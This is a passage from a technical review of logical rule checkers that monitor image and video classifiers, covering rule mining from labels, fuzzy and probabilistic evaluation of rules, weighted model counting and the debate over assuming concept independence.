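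Kirchheim and colleagues mention that a network could enforce the exclusions itself if it had one output per level that picks a single answer. The exclusions would then always hold, but the checker could no longer use an output of both "ape" and "monkey" as a sign that the network is confused.

Driving rules mostly come from common knowledge. In *ROAD-R*, Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022) presented the first public driving dataset with requirements in logical form. Its 243 requirements cover 41 labels that a box around an object can have, so a table of all label combinations would have 2⁴¹ entries, about 2.2 trillion. *Spatiotemporal Event Graphs for Dynamic Scene Understanding* (2023) explains that the team checked that every requirement held for every labeled box. They included "A traffic light cannot be red and green at the same time" but left out norms such as "pedestrians should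 cross at crossings", because real pedestrians ignore them. Training on data that satisfy a rule does not teach a network to satisfy it, as six leading networks still produced outputs that broke the requirements more than 90% of the time.

Whether to include the crossing rule depends on what an alarm should mean. If an alarm should indicate a network error, the rules must hold for every correct output, and the crossing rule doesn't. If it should indicate something unusual in the street, a pedestrian between parked cars is reasonable to report.

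Checking rules against labels is also risky, because the labels may be wrong. According to *Machine Learning with Requirements* (2023), some vehicles in the training data are labeled both "incoming" and "outgoing", which is impossible. A procedure that keeps only rules with no exceptions in the labels would discard the correct rule that no vehicle can be both.

Kirchheim and colleagues prove that, with a strict yes/no check, adding rules can only shrink the set of permitted combinations, so an image that failed before will still fail. They conclude that a system with more and more concepts and rules tends toward rejecting everything, which makes it less usable but, under reasonable assumptions, not less safe. This need not hold if rules have weights, because a negative weight can make a suspicious image look more normal.

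### Rules translated by language models

Language models can now write some of the rules. In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave language models a description in ordinary English and a list of concepts, and asked for a logical formula. If the formula had a syntax error, they showed the model the error message and let it try again. Strong models often produced formulas close to those of human experts, though the results depended on how detailed the description was. Supplying the concepts made the task easier than it would be in practice, where choosing them is part of the work.

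The study also contains a useful way to compare a draft rule with the intended one, which is to count the combinations that each permits. Three yes/no concepts have eight combinations, and the stop-sign rule permits five. Here are three plausible mistakes:

| Draft | Permitted | Wrongly permitted | Wrongly excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| stop sign implies (red or octagon) | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| stop sign if and only if (red and octagon) | 4 | 0 | 1 |
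| (red and octagon) implies stop sign | 7 | 3 | 1 |

Bortolotti and colleagues call a draft permissive if it only permits too much, strict if it only excludes too much, and incomparable if it does both. In a rule checker, wrongly permitting a combination leads to missed violations, and wrongly excluding one leads to false alarms. The count weights every combination equally, regardless of how often it occurs. For example, the "if and only if" version excludes red octagons that are not stop signs, which make up one in five permitted combinations but perhaps one in a million photographs.

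Bortolotti and colleagues found that errors in a valid formula sometimes hardly affected the final predictions. This may not hold for monitoring. They used the formulas to constrain a network that also learned from labeled examples, whereas a monitor relies on the rule alone to decide what counts as a violation.

### Mining rules from labels

If nobody knows the rules, a program can look for regularities in the concept labels. For two concepts A and B, the confidence of "A implies B" is the share of images with A that also have B:

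confidence = (images with A and B) / (images with A)

Ascárate and colleagues define the support of the rule as the share of all images that have A. By default, their program considers only concepts with a support of at least 0.05. It adds "A implies B" if the confidence is at least 0.995 and "A implies not B" if the confidence is at most 0.005, and it stops at 25 rules. In a set of 10,000 images, A must therefore appear in at least 500. If it appears in exactly 500, the rule can have at most two exceptions.

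These thresholds can admit rules between unrelated concepts. Suppose B appears in 0.3% of images, independently of A. Then about 0.3% of the images with A also contain B, and the program adds "A implies not B". In the home videos of VidOR, an adult pushes a child in one of 835 validation videos, so nearly any common concept would appear to exclude it. A statistic called lift, which divides the confidence by the overall share of images with B, helps identify such rules. A lift of 1 means that A makes no difference to how often B appears.

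The rules in the published experiments are much looser than the defaults. The 25 simple rules for VidOR have confidences between 0.754 and 0.915. One of them, "baby seat implies baby", has a confidence of 0.857 and a lift of 5.61. It reflects a real connection, since a baby appears in only about 15% of all the videos. But about 34 of the 237 training videos with a baby seat are exceptions, presumably because the seat is empty.

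Some rules for CLEVRER, the videos of colliding shapes, are looser still. One requires that if a sphere and a cylinder collide, such a collision happens in the first half of the video and also involves an object that entered the scene earlier. It holds in 1,148 videos and fails in 1,212. The same rule for spheres and cubes holds in 1,041 and fails in 1,015. Each pair of numbers adds up to the number of validation videos with that kind of collision, so the counts appear to describe the test videos, not the training videos. Ascárate and colleagues also wrote some CLEVRER rules by hand, including "a sphere and a cube collide implies that they collide in the first half". They describe these rules as consistent with the definitions of the events, but the definitions support only the reverse, that colliding in the first half implies colliding. Of the 2,056 videos in which a sphere and a cube collide,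 586 have no such collision in the first half.

A detector that finds these videos has evaluated a formula correctly, but it has not found anything abnormal. Where violations outnumber the cases that obey the rule, "anomaly" is the wrong word. Scores on such rules still indicate how well a system combines uncertain concepts, which is what Ascárate and colleagues mainly wanted to measure.

Loose rules are practical for testing because a test needs images that break the rule, and a very good rule has hardly any. On Open Images, "bicycle wheel implies bicycle" was among the more sensible rules, and it is the only one without an AUROC, apparently because no test image broke it. Researchers could photograph staged violations instead, such as repainted signs. Testing on loose rules is easier, but it doesn't show how well the system would find rare violations of strict rules.

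### How completed labels make a rule unbreakable

Taxonomies cause a different problem when the labels follow the same hierarchy as the rules, because annotators often give an object only its most specific name. A picture may have the label "Labrador" but not "dog", and a network trained on it would learn that the picture contains no dog. Ascárate and colleagues correct this on Open Images by having the program mark every broader concept as present whenever a narrower one is.

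After this step, every image labeled "Labrador" is also labeled "dog", so the rule "Labrador implies dog" has no violations to detect and its AUROC cannot be computed. The home videos have a similar guarantee, because the program adds "adult" and "baby" whenever the labels include "adult watches baby".

Ascárate and colleagues therefore reversed the direction and tested rules from the broad concept to the narrow one, such as "furniture implies chair", "building implies skyscraper" and "tree implies palm tree". Images can violate these rules, and most do. The paper's table of validation labels lists 3,611 images with a tree and 122 with a palm tree, so about 97% of the tree images violate the last rule. A high score on that rule means the system can tell palm trees from other trees. Ascárate and colleagues say that such violations signal missing detail relative to the chosen rule and do not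 contradict the taxonomy.

Detectors can break the original rules even though labels cannot. One network may output "gibbon" while another outputs "not an ape", and the primate checker relies on this kind of conflict. "Labrador implies dog" would be a sensible rule for a monitor in use, but completed labels cannot show how well it works. A better test would measure how often such conflicts coincide with wrong classifications.

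The table of validation labels also lists 5,095 images with a car but only 1,545 with a vehicle, so many images labeled "car" were not also labeled "vehicle". If the same labels were used to grade the detectors, a detector that correctly found a vehicle in an image labeled "car" but not "vehicle" was marked wrong. That may explain much of the low AUROC of the "vehicle" and "land vehicle" detectors.

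### Searching for rules with outlier images

Kirchheim and Ortmeier used a program to choose rules by how well they separate normal images from outliers. They applied it to CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs labeled for 40 yes/no concepts such as "young" and "wearing lipstick". The program searched 702 candidate rules built from 14 of these concepts. Each rule was a single concept or an implication, with negation allowed. The outliers were pictures of textures.

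Trying every set of candidates would take 2⁷⁰² evaluations, so the search is greedy. It starts with no rules and goes through the candidates once. For each candidate, it fits a detector with the rules chosen so far plus the new one, measures the AUROC on validation images, and keeps the candidate only if the AUROC rises by at least one percentage point. This takes 702 evaluations, but the result may depend on the order of the candidates, and the search can miss two rules that help only in combination. The search kept five rules:

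- Everyone is young.
- Heavy makeup implies gray hair.
- Lipstick implies gray hair.
- Lipstick implies no beard.
- Not male implies no beard.

The first three rules are absurd as statements about people. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, examined 10,136 CelebA images, of which 4,008 were labeled "heavy makeup" and 542 "gray hair". Even if all 542 gray-hair images were also labeled "heavy makeup", at least 3,466 of the 4,008 heavy-makeup images (86%) would break the second rule.

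How can such a rule help? Kirchheim and Ortmeier's detector gives each rule a weight, which it adds to an image's outlier score if the image breaks the rule. It fits the weights to normal faces, and they can be negative. Two yes/no concepts have four combinations, and an implication is true for three of them, or 75%. If the makeup rule were the only one, its weight would be positive if more than 75% of normal faces satisfied it and negative if fewer did. By Wu and colleagues' counts at most 66% do, which gives a weight w of about −0.4 or lower, from

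3eʷ/(3eʷ + 1) = 0.66

Breaking the rule would then make an image look more normal. The other four rules share some of its concepts and could change the weight, but this is a plausible reading of what the search found. A picture with heavy makeup and no gray hair is probably a face, and a picture of a brick wall is less likely to produce that combination, so the rule would help tell faces from textures. The rules performed about as badly as guessing when used as strict requirements.

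Without the penalty of one percentage point, the search kept 40 rules and did worse on new data. Kirchheim and Ortmeier also repeated the search with each of their other outlier sets and tested the resulting rules on outliers that the search had not used. The rules usually still improved an existing detector, but those found with random noise did not. So the rules describe how faces differ from one particular set of other pictures, and rules meant to describe faces themselves have to be checked against faces.

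The rules are hard to check with these labels. Wu and colleagues had two people independently label the same 1,000 images. They disagreed about "heavy makeup" on 181 images, "young" on 169 and "wearing lipstick" on 133, so whether a face breaks a rule about these concepts depends partly on who labels it. Other concepts are clear enough, but the original labels are often wrong. Of 500 images whose labels indicated a beard, 39% showed none. Such errors can make a mining program miss good rules. If the consequent's label is wrong for 1% of the images with the antecedent, a rule with no real exceptions has a confidence of 0.99, which is below the threshold of 0.995.

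### Missing concepts, contradictions and rare cases

A rule can only mention concepts that the system detects. A stop sign seen from behind is a gray octagon, so it breaks the example rule. Changing the rule to "stop sign and seen from the front implies red and octagon" would require a detector for the camera's viewing direction relative to the sign. Ascárate and colleagues warn that with too few concepts, rules end up either vacuous or constantly violated.

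Missing concepts also distort tests. The Open Images experiments used only about 50 common classes, which did not include "truck". Because the program completed labels only within those classes, a picture of a truck could lack the label "vehicle", and every rule about vehicles would then count as satisfied. A system that recognized the vehicle and correctly reported a violation would have been scored as wrong. Ascárate and colleagues removed such images from the evaluation.

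Contradictory rules can be hard to notice. If no combination of concepts satisfies all the rules, a strict checker rejects every image, and the fault is obvious. Bortolotti and colleagues excluded such rule sets from their benchmark because they leave a constrained network with no possible output. But suppose that one rule is "stop sign implies red", another is "stop sign implies blue", and the color network always picks exactly one color. Every stop sign breaks at least one of these rules, while a bicycle satisfies both. A program that only checks whether all the rules can be true together will therefore find no problem. To catch the conflict, it has to repeat the check for each rule with the antecedent assumed true. The traffic-sign rules pass this test, since each of the 43 sign types has a permitted combination. Rules that pass can still be unrealistic. The five CelebA rules pass, but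 enforcing them strictly would require everybody wearing lipstick to be young, gray-haired and beardless.

Weighted rules tolerate contradictions better than unweighted ones. Fitting the weights to data determines how much each rule counts, and an image that breaks one of two conflicting rules does not necessarily raise an alarm.

The most serious problem with mined rules is that they can cause rare but legitimate cases to be flagged as errors. Suppose a dataset has 5,000 pictures of women, 20 of whom have beards. The rule "not male implies no beard" has a confidence of 0.996 and passes the default threshold. A checker with perfect detectors would then flag all 20. The false-alarm rate would be only 0.4% across all the women, but 100% for women with beards. Better detectors would not help, because the error is in the rule.

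Kirchheim and Ortmeier flag this rule from their own results as potentially insensitive. They argue that a written rule at least makes the bias visible, so an engineer can delete the rule or lower its weight, which is much harder with a bias inside a neural network. This is an advantage only if somebody reads the rules. In the example, they would only need to look at the 20 photographs that break the rule before adopting it.

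## Computing how true a rule is from uncertain concepts

A yes/no evaluation turns every concept probability into true or false before applying the rule, so a "red" probability of 0.49 counts the same as 0.01. Soft truth propagation keeps the probabilities. The program works up the rule graph in the same order as before, but each node now holds a number between 0 and 1, which its operator computes from the numbers below it. If a and b are the values of A and B, the usual formulas are:

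| Formula | Value |
|---|---|
| not A | 1 − a |
| A and B | ab |
| A or B | a + b − ab |
| A implies B | 1 − a + ab |
| A if and only if B | ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) |

These independence formulas give correct probabilities if A and B are independent given the image, meaning that once the image is known, learning whether A is true would not change the probability of B. The formula for "and" is the definition of independence, and the others follow from it. For example, "A implies B" fails only if A is true and B is false, which has probability a(1 − b), so it holds with probability 1 − a(1 − b) = 1 − a + ab. When all the inputs are 0 or 1, the formulas reproduce the truth tables.

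The blue stop sign had probabilities of 0.95 for "stop sign", 0.10 for "red" and 0.90 for "octagon". The "and" node gets 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09, and the root gets 1 − 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.09, or about 0.14. The violation score is therefore about 0.86. If the color detector had given "red" 0.90, as it might for an ordinary sign, the "and" node would get 0.81 and the violation score would be 0.95 × 0.19, or about 0.18.

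With the recalibrated probabilities of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.75, the blue sign's score falls to 0.66. The ordinary sign, whose "red" probability becomes 0.75, rises to 0.35. The blue sign still scores higher, but the gap has shrunk from 0.68 to 0.30, and the blue sign no longer exceeds an alarm threshold of 0.7. Engineers therefore have to choose the threshold after calibrating the detectors.

### Other formulas for "and" and "or"

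Fuzzy logic allows truth values between 0 and 1. It has several formulas for each operator, all of which match the truth tables when the inputs are 0 or 1. The product version uses the independence formulas for "and" and "or". The Gödel version takes the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or". The Łukasiewicz version uses max(0, a + b − 1) for "and" and min(1, a + b) for "or". The table applies these versions to "red" and "octagon" for the blue sign, the recalibrated blue sign and the ordinary sign.

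| Version | and: 0.10, 0.90 | and: 0.25, 0.75 | and: 0.90, 0.90 | or: 0.10, 0.90 | or: 0.25, 0.75 | or: 0.90, 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Gödel | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For two concepts the choice makes little difference to "and". It matters more in long rules. If a rule requires ten parts and each detector gives 0.95, the product is 0.60, the minimum is 0.95 and the Łukasiewicz value is 0.50. The minimum depends only on the weakest part, so it cannot distinguish an image with one doubtful part from an image with ten. The other two versions add up small doubts, so a normal image can come close to failing a long rule. (Implication has several fuzzy versions too.)

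### Degrees of truth and probabilities of truth

The right formula depends on what the numbers mean. An orange-red sign in full daylight might be red to a degree of 0.6, with no uncertainty about its color. A sign at dusk might be either fully red or fully blue, with a probability of 0.6 that it is red. Fuzzy logic was made for degrees, and it computes the value of "A and B" from the values of A and B alone.

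In general, the probability of "A and B" cannot be calculated from the probabilities of A and B alone. On a fair coin toss, heads and tails each have a probability of 0.5. The probability of "heads and tails" is 0, while that of "heads and heads" is 0.5, even though both combine 0.5 with 0.5. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) make a related point in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* about networks that learn to combine probabilities. If two independent events have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2, the probability that both occur is 0.14, but a network can output a different number that is still between 0 and 1.

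Concept detectors train on yes/no labels with cross-entropy, so their outputs estimate probabilities, and the product version is the natural choice. But if annotators disagree about whether orange signs are red, the detector's output for an orange sign estimates the share of annotators who would call it red, and this probability resembles a degree of redness.

### A test of fuzzy and yes/no rules

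In 2022, Schwalbe and colleagues tested how much the choice matters, using the body-part monitor described earlier, whose rule was that a body part implies a person. The yes/no version first used a cutoff to convert every value to true or false, while the fuzzy versions used the values directly. The monitor scored each photograph by averaging the violations over windows of 33 by 33 pixels and taking the highest average. A photograph counted as faulty if at least half the pixels in any such window belonged to a person the detector had missed.

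The table shows results without calibration. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of faulty images caught and the share of alarms that are correct.

| Version | Smaller detector: AUROC | F1 at threshold 0.5 | Best F1 | Larger detector: AUROC | F1 at threshold 0.5 | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 0.671 | 0.421 | 0.749 | 0.619 | 0.146 | 0.455 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.690 | 0.557 | 0.752 | 0.632 | 0.282 | 0.462 |
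| Product | 0.689 | 0.500 | 0.751 | 0.632 | 0.244 | 0.466 |

The fuzzy versions raised the AUROC by only one or two points. They were much better at the default threshold, but this advantage nearly disappeared when each version used its best threshold. Fuzzy rules would therefore help most when engineers have no data for tuning the threshold.

A second rule, that a person has a body part, was meant to catch cases where the detector reported a person who wasn't there. After calibration, the yes/no and product versions had AUROCs of 0.986 and 0.985 on the smaller detector, but the Łukasiewicz version had only 0.889. This may be because its "or" adds the values, so five body parts at 0.2 each give a total of 1, as if a body part were certainly present.

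None of the versions was good at catching nearly every faulty image without also flagging many sound ones. Schwalbe and colleagues also report F10, a score that weights catching faulty images far more heavily than avoiding false alarms. Every version scored 0.975 on the larger detector, but with the reported 27.7% of images faulty, flagging every image would score the same. On the smaller detector every version scored 0.993, which is what flagging every image would score if about 58% were faulty. The setting mentioned earlier, which caught at least 98% of the faulty images, was therefore probably not much better than flagging everything. A stricter setting was more informative because at least 95% of its alarms were correct, though the reported minimum for the share of faulty images it caught was only 10%.

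### When a concept appears twice

Soft truth propagation goes wrong when the same concept reaches a node by two routes, because it treats the two occurrences as independent. For example, "A if and only if not A" is always false, so its probability should be 0. But if A has probability p, the formula gives p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 at p = 0.5 and still 0.18 at p = 0.9.

Ascárate and colleagues used this error to rank Open Images photographs labeled "man" by the score of "man if and only if not man". They found that the top-ranked photographs looked more distorted and less typical. Since 2p(1 − p) is highest at p = 0.5, these are the photographs for which the "man" detector's output is most uncertain.

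More ordinary rules have the same problem. "Stop sign implies red, and stop sign implies octagon" means the same as the example rule but mentions "stop sign" twice. If a blurry image has probabilities of 0.5 for "stop sign" and 0.1 each for "red" and "octagon", the example rule gives a violation score of 0.5 × (1 − 0.01), or about 0.50. In the longer version, each implication has the value 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55, their product is 0.30, and the violation score is 0.70. This score is too high, because only a stop sign can break the rule and the probability of a stop sign is 0.5.

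Propagation is exact if the concepts are independent and none appears twice in a rule, because the inputs of every node then share no concepts and are also independent. Rewriting a rule can sometimes remove a repetition, but not always. For example, one CLEVRER rule has the form "(A implies B) and (B implies C)", where A is a collision between two kinds of object, B is such a collision in the first half of the video, and C is a collision involving an object that entered the scene earlier. Every way of writing this rule with the five operators repeats at least one concept.

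### Counting and compiling

Weighted model counting avoids the problem by going through whole combinations of truth values. It gives each combination a probability and adds up the probabilities of those that satisfy the rule. If the concepts are independent, the probability of a combination is the product of the probabilities of its parts. Three of the eight combinations break the stop-sign rule:

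| Stop sign | Red | Octagon | Probability for the blue sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | true | 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.7695 |
| true | false | false | 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.0855 |
| true | true | false | 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.0095 |

They add up to 0.8645, the same violation score as before, because this rule repeats no concept. For "A if and only if not A", neither of the two combinations satisfies the formula, so the count is 0 for any p.

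A single rule rarely mentions enough concepts to make the number of combinations a problem, but the probability that all the rules hold together can depend on every concept in the system, such as all 41 labels of the driving dataset. Dickens, Pryor and colleagues (2024), in *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems*, point out that weighted model counting is #P-complete or worse. A neural network runs in time polynomial in its size, so no network of polynomial size can solve such problems in general unless #P equals P, which few researchers expect.

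Many formulas have enough structure to avoid the full list. In the CLEVRER rule, one can split on B. If B is true, the rule requires C. If B is false, it requires "not A". With a, b and c as the probabilities, this gives

P(rule) = bc + (1 − b)(1 − a)

Adding is correct because B cannot be both true and false, and multiplying is correct because the factors in each product share no concept. A circuit whose additions and multiplications all meet these conditions gives the exact probability in one pass. Suppose a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 0. The circuit gives 0, which is correct because one of the two implications must fail when A is true and C is false. Propagation through the original graph gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

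A compiler builds the circuit once, before the monitor goes into use. As Marra and colleagues explain, evaluating the circuit takes time proportional to its size, but in the worst case that size grows exponentially with the size of the formula. Some systems therefore allow only kinds of formula that have small circuits, and others compute approximate answers.

Marra and colleagues also describe counting methods that keep a guaranteed lower and upper bound and tighten both as they run. These suit an alarm well because the program can stop once the lower bound passes the alarm threshold. For the blue sign, the first combination in the table contributes 0.77 to the violation score, so with a threshold of 0.5 the program could stop there.

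### What the concept probabilities leave open

Counting and compiling deal with repeated concepts, but they still need a probability for every combination. Multiplying concept probabilities provides one only if the concepts are independent. Without that assumption, the two probabilities a and b allow a range:

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(a, b)

The ends of this range are the Łukasiewicz and Gödel versions of "and". For "or", the probability lies between max(a, b), the Gödel version, and min(1, a + b), the Łukasiewicz version. So these formulas are useful as bounds on probabilities, even for people who don't care about degrees of truth.

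The same reasoning gives limits for the violation score of the stop-sign rule:

| Image | Under independence | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue sign | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Ordinary sign | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Blue sign, recalibrated | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Ordinary sign, recalibrated | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.50 |

With the original probabilities, any threshold between 0.20 and 0.85 separates the two signs, however the concepts depend on each other. After recalibration, only thresholds between 0.50 and 0.56 are guaranteed to separate them. In general, the range of possible probabilities for "A and B" is as wide as the smallest of a, b, 1 − a and 1 − b, so dependence hardly matters when either concept's probability is close to 0 or 1.

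This dependence arises when the same doubt affects several concepts in an image, which is different from concepts occurring together across a dataset. Red and octagonal shapes occur together on German roads, but the formulas still work well on a clear photograph if the detectors are nearly certain of both. Suppose instead that a truck hides most of a sign, and what remains could equally well belong to a stop sign or to a Keep Right sign, which is a blue circle. "Stop sign", "red" and "octagon" then each have a probability of 0.5. Neither possibility breaks the rule, so the correct violation score is 0, but the independence formulas give 0.5 × (1 − 0.25), or about 0.38.

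### Still scenes and collisions

Ascárate and colleagues tested the independence formulas on two datasets that they expected to differ in how independent the concepts were. In CLEVR, which consists of still images of colored shapes, the concepts were mostly separate facts, such as whether there is a blue sphere, and the formulas had a mean AUROC of 0.9995. In CLEVRER, which consists of videos, the concepts included collisions and their timing, and the mean AUROC fell to 0.750 over 26 rules. Ascárate and colleagues conclude that the formulas' main weakness is the assumption of independence.

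The event concepts certainly depend on each other. Take the rule that if a sphere and a cube collide, they collide in the first half of the video. A collision in the first half is itself a collision, so the probability that the rule fails is P(collision) − P(collision in the first half). The independence formula instead gives P(collision) × (1 − P(collision in the first half)). Consider two videos:

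| Video | P(collision) | P(collision in the first half) | Correct violation score | Independence formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The formula ranks the videos in the wrong order, and such mistakes lower the AUROC. A subtraction would fix the problem here, provided the detectors never give the early collision a higher probability than the collision.

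But the comparison does not isolate the effect of dependence, because detector quality also changed. The detectors for collisions between a sphere and an object of a given color had AUROCs of about 0.96, and the ten simple rules about such collisions averaged 0.84. For collisions between a sphere and a cube or cylinder, the detectors reached only about 0.75, and the four simple rules averaged 0.64. Both groups of rules have the same logical form and the same kind of dependence, so the difference must come largely from the detectors. Learned operators, which do not assume independence, raised the mean over all 26 rules to 0.833 but also averaged 0.64 on those four rules.

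The other datasets fit this reading. The concept detectors had a mean AUROC of 0.948 on Open Images, 0.921 on CLEVRER and 0.679 on VidOR. On the rules, the independence formulas scored 0.821, 0.750 and 0.490, so they did no better than guessing on VidOR's home videos. Repeated concepts explain little of the drop on CLEVRER, since the four rules of the form "(A implies B) and (B implies C)" averaged 0.744, close to the overall mean. Dependence probably accounts for part of the fall from 0.9995 to 0.750, and weak detectors for much of the rest. A fairer test would use equally accurate detectors for both kinds of concept.

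### The dispute over independence

Researchers who combine neural networks with logic have argued about this assumption since 2024, mostly about how it affects training. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that the vast majority of systems make it because it lets them use existing model counters and compilers. According to *Moose* (2026), it was still almost universal among systems that compile their rules.

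The criticism began with *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024). Their example is a traffic light that cannot be red and green at once. A network that cannot tell which light is on should be able to give "only red" and "only green" a probability of 0.5 each. An independent model cannot do this, because it computes the probability of both lights as P(red) × P(green), which is 0 only if one of the factors is 0. If training pushes the probability of the rule toward 1 (an approach called semantic loss), the model has to become certain that one particular light is off, without any evidence about which. Van Krieken and colleagues prove more generally that an independent model satisfies a rule with certainty only if it is certain of enough concepts to guarantee the rule by themselves.

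Faronius and Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, replied that the cause was the training data, because the 2024 analysis had used only examples that satisfy the rule. They represented each light by a handwritten digit, 1 for on and 0 for off, and labeled each pair of digits only by whether it obeyed the rule. When trained on both obeying and violating pairs, the networks learned to recognize each light correctly, even though the model was independent. Without the violating pairs, they predicted that both lights were off for every image, including those with both lights on.

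Faronius and Dos Martires also argue that independence does not have to limit what a system can express, because rules can build dependent concepts out of independent choices. In the traffic light example, U means that a light is on and V means that it is the red one. "Red" is then "U and V", and "green" is "U and not V". With P(U) = 1 and P(V) = 0.5, each light has a probability of 0.5 of being on, and the two are never on together.

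Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) answered in a second paper, *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, that the digit experiment was too easy because its labels determined what each digit meant. They chose a task without this property. The networks saw two digits, each 0 or 1, and were trained only on whether the digits differed, so swapping the meanings of 0 and 1 changes no label. All 20 training runs solved the task, but 11 learned the swapped meanings, with high confidence.

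For a pair of different digits, a model that represented the ambiguity would give "0, 1" and "1, 0" a probability of 0.5 each. A model that treats the digits as independent would have to give 0 and 1 equal probability for each digit. All four combinations would then be equally likely, and the model would predict the label no better than chance. A network with a separate output for each combination, trained with a suitable loss, learned to split the probability evenly between "0, 1" and "1, 0". Van Krieken and colleagues accept that extra choices like U and V can express dependence, but note that the programs in shared benchmarks do not include any.

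In November 2026, Marra and colleagues described the belief that neurosymbolic systems need independent concepts as one of the field's misconceptions. They call independence a modeling choice and point to Markov logic networks and other models in which concepts depend on each other directly. In their view, the results about shortcuts hold for models that impose independence and do not count against the whole field. That seems fair to both sides, but the results still matter to anyone using one of the many systems that impose independence.

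A monitor's detectors usually train on labeled concepts, so the labels fix what "red" means and the bias from training on rules alone does not arise. The limit on what independent probabilities can express still applies. Van Krieken and colleagues note that this limit is harmless if the image fully determines the concepts, but that independence fails if part of the view is blocked, as with the sign behind the truck.

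*A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) lists ensembles and joint distributions over the concepts among the existing ways around the limit. In an ensemble, if one independent model predicts "red on, green off" and another predicts "red off, green on", averaging their probabilities for each combination gives the even split that neither could express alone. The program has to average the combinations, because averaging the concept probabilities first and then multiplying them gives both lights 0.5 and loses the dependence. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) instead adds weights from background knowledge to the model count, within a compiled circuit whose evaluation time is still linear in the circuit's size.

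### Including each detector's error rates

All of these calculations assume the concept probabilities are correct. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) presents FLUENT, which instead measures how often each detector is wrong. FLUENT reduces the detector's output to yes or no. It uses a labeled test set to estimate how often the detector outputs "yes" when the concept is present and when it is absent, and it separately estimates how common the concept is.

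Suppose 30% of signs are red, and a color detector answers "not red" for 10% of the red signs and 95% of the others. After the answer "not red", the probability that the sign is red is

(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 0.04

If the detector missed 40% of the red signs, the probability would be 0.15, because the same answer is weaker evidence when it comes from a worse detector. The disadvantage is that FLUENT ignores the detector's confidence on this particular image, so outputs of 0.51 and 0.99 both become "yes".

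FLUENT uses these numbers to choose which of several expert rules best explains a classification. Under one rule, for example, a bumble bee has a fuzzy body and no dense hair on its hind legs. Each rule's score is a weighted model count. For each combination of concept values that satisfies the rule, FLUENT multiplies together how common each value is and how likely the detector's answer would be given that value. It adds up these products and multiplies the sum by the probability that the classifier would output its label for the rule's class. Finally, it scales the rules' scores to sum to 1.

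The calculation still assumes that the concepts are independent before the rules apply and that the detectors make errors independently. Mirhaji and colleagues call these assumptions approximations and note that using a shared network does not justify them. They also assume that exactly one rule holds for every image, so FLUENT cannot detect an image that breaks all the rules and instead picks the rule that fits best. A monitor could use the same error rates to add up the probabilities of the concept combinations that break a rule, but the paper does not test this.

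Mirhaji and colleagues tested FLUENT with 12 pretrained networks. On synthetic images with 16 concepts and six rules, the classifier based on a ResNet-50, an older network, was right 39.0% of the time, while the class of the rule FLUENT chose was right 85.3% of the time. On photographs of bees, with four concepts and three rules, the chosen rule's class was right less often than the classifier for all 12 networks, by 1.5 to 21.8 percentage points. The concept detectors had trained on selected examples, and in photographs taken outdoors a leg may be hidden or carry no pollen.

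Another reason for caution is that FLUENT scores each rule only on the concepts it mentions, which can favor short rules. If every detector's answers were coin flips, a rule with two concepts would get a factor of 1/4 and a rule with four would get 1/16. All 600 bee photographs in the test were also used to estimate the classifier's error rates, and the "correct" concepts for each photograph came from the type of bee, not from looking at the picture. Most importantly, the tests did not include the same rules scored without error rates, so the gains on synthetic images may come from the concepts and rules alone.

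## Weighting implication rules by the strength of the antecedent

Few street photographs show a stop sign, so the rule that a stop sign must be a red octagon holds for nearly all of them, whatever colors and shapes they contain. This keeps false alarms down, but satisfying the rule reveals little about most images. When the program is unsure whether an image shows a stop sign, it is unclear how much a missing red octagon should count. Ascárate and colleagues multiply the violation score of an implication by a weight that grows with the probability of its antecedent.

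### Rules that hold because they do not apply

The implication "if A then B" fails in only one of its four cases, when A is true and B is false, whereas "A if and only if B" fails in two and "A and B" in three. A violated implication therefore indicates one specific fault, that an expected feature is missing.

Vacuous truth can make contradictory rules look reliable. In VidOR, about 237 of the 7,000 training videos contain a baby seat, and 203 of those also contain a baby. "Baby seat implies baby" holds in 99.5% of the videos, and "baby seat implies no baby" holds in 97.1%. The rules contradict each other whenever there is a baby seat, but most videos don't have one, and both rules automatically hold in those videos.

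An implication is trivially true for any object that doesn't satisfy its antecedent, and this distorts averages the most. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) compares two sets of observations. The first has a thousand black ravens and one raven of another color, and the second has a thousand objects that are neither black nor ravens and one raven that is not black. Averaging gives "All ravens are black" the same truth value for both sets, even though the only raven in the second set breaks the rule.

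The same thing happens when a program averages over rules instead of images. A blue stop sign breaks one of the 43 German traffic-sign rules but still satisfies 98% of them, because the other 42 hold vacuously.

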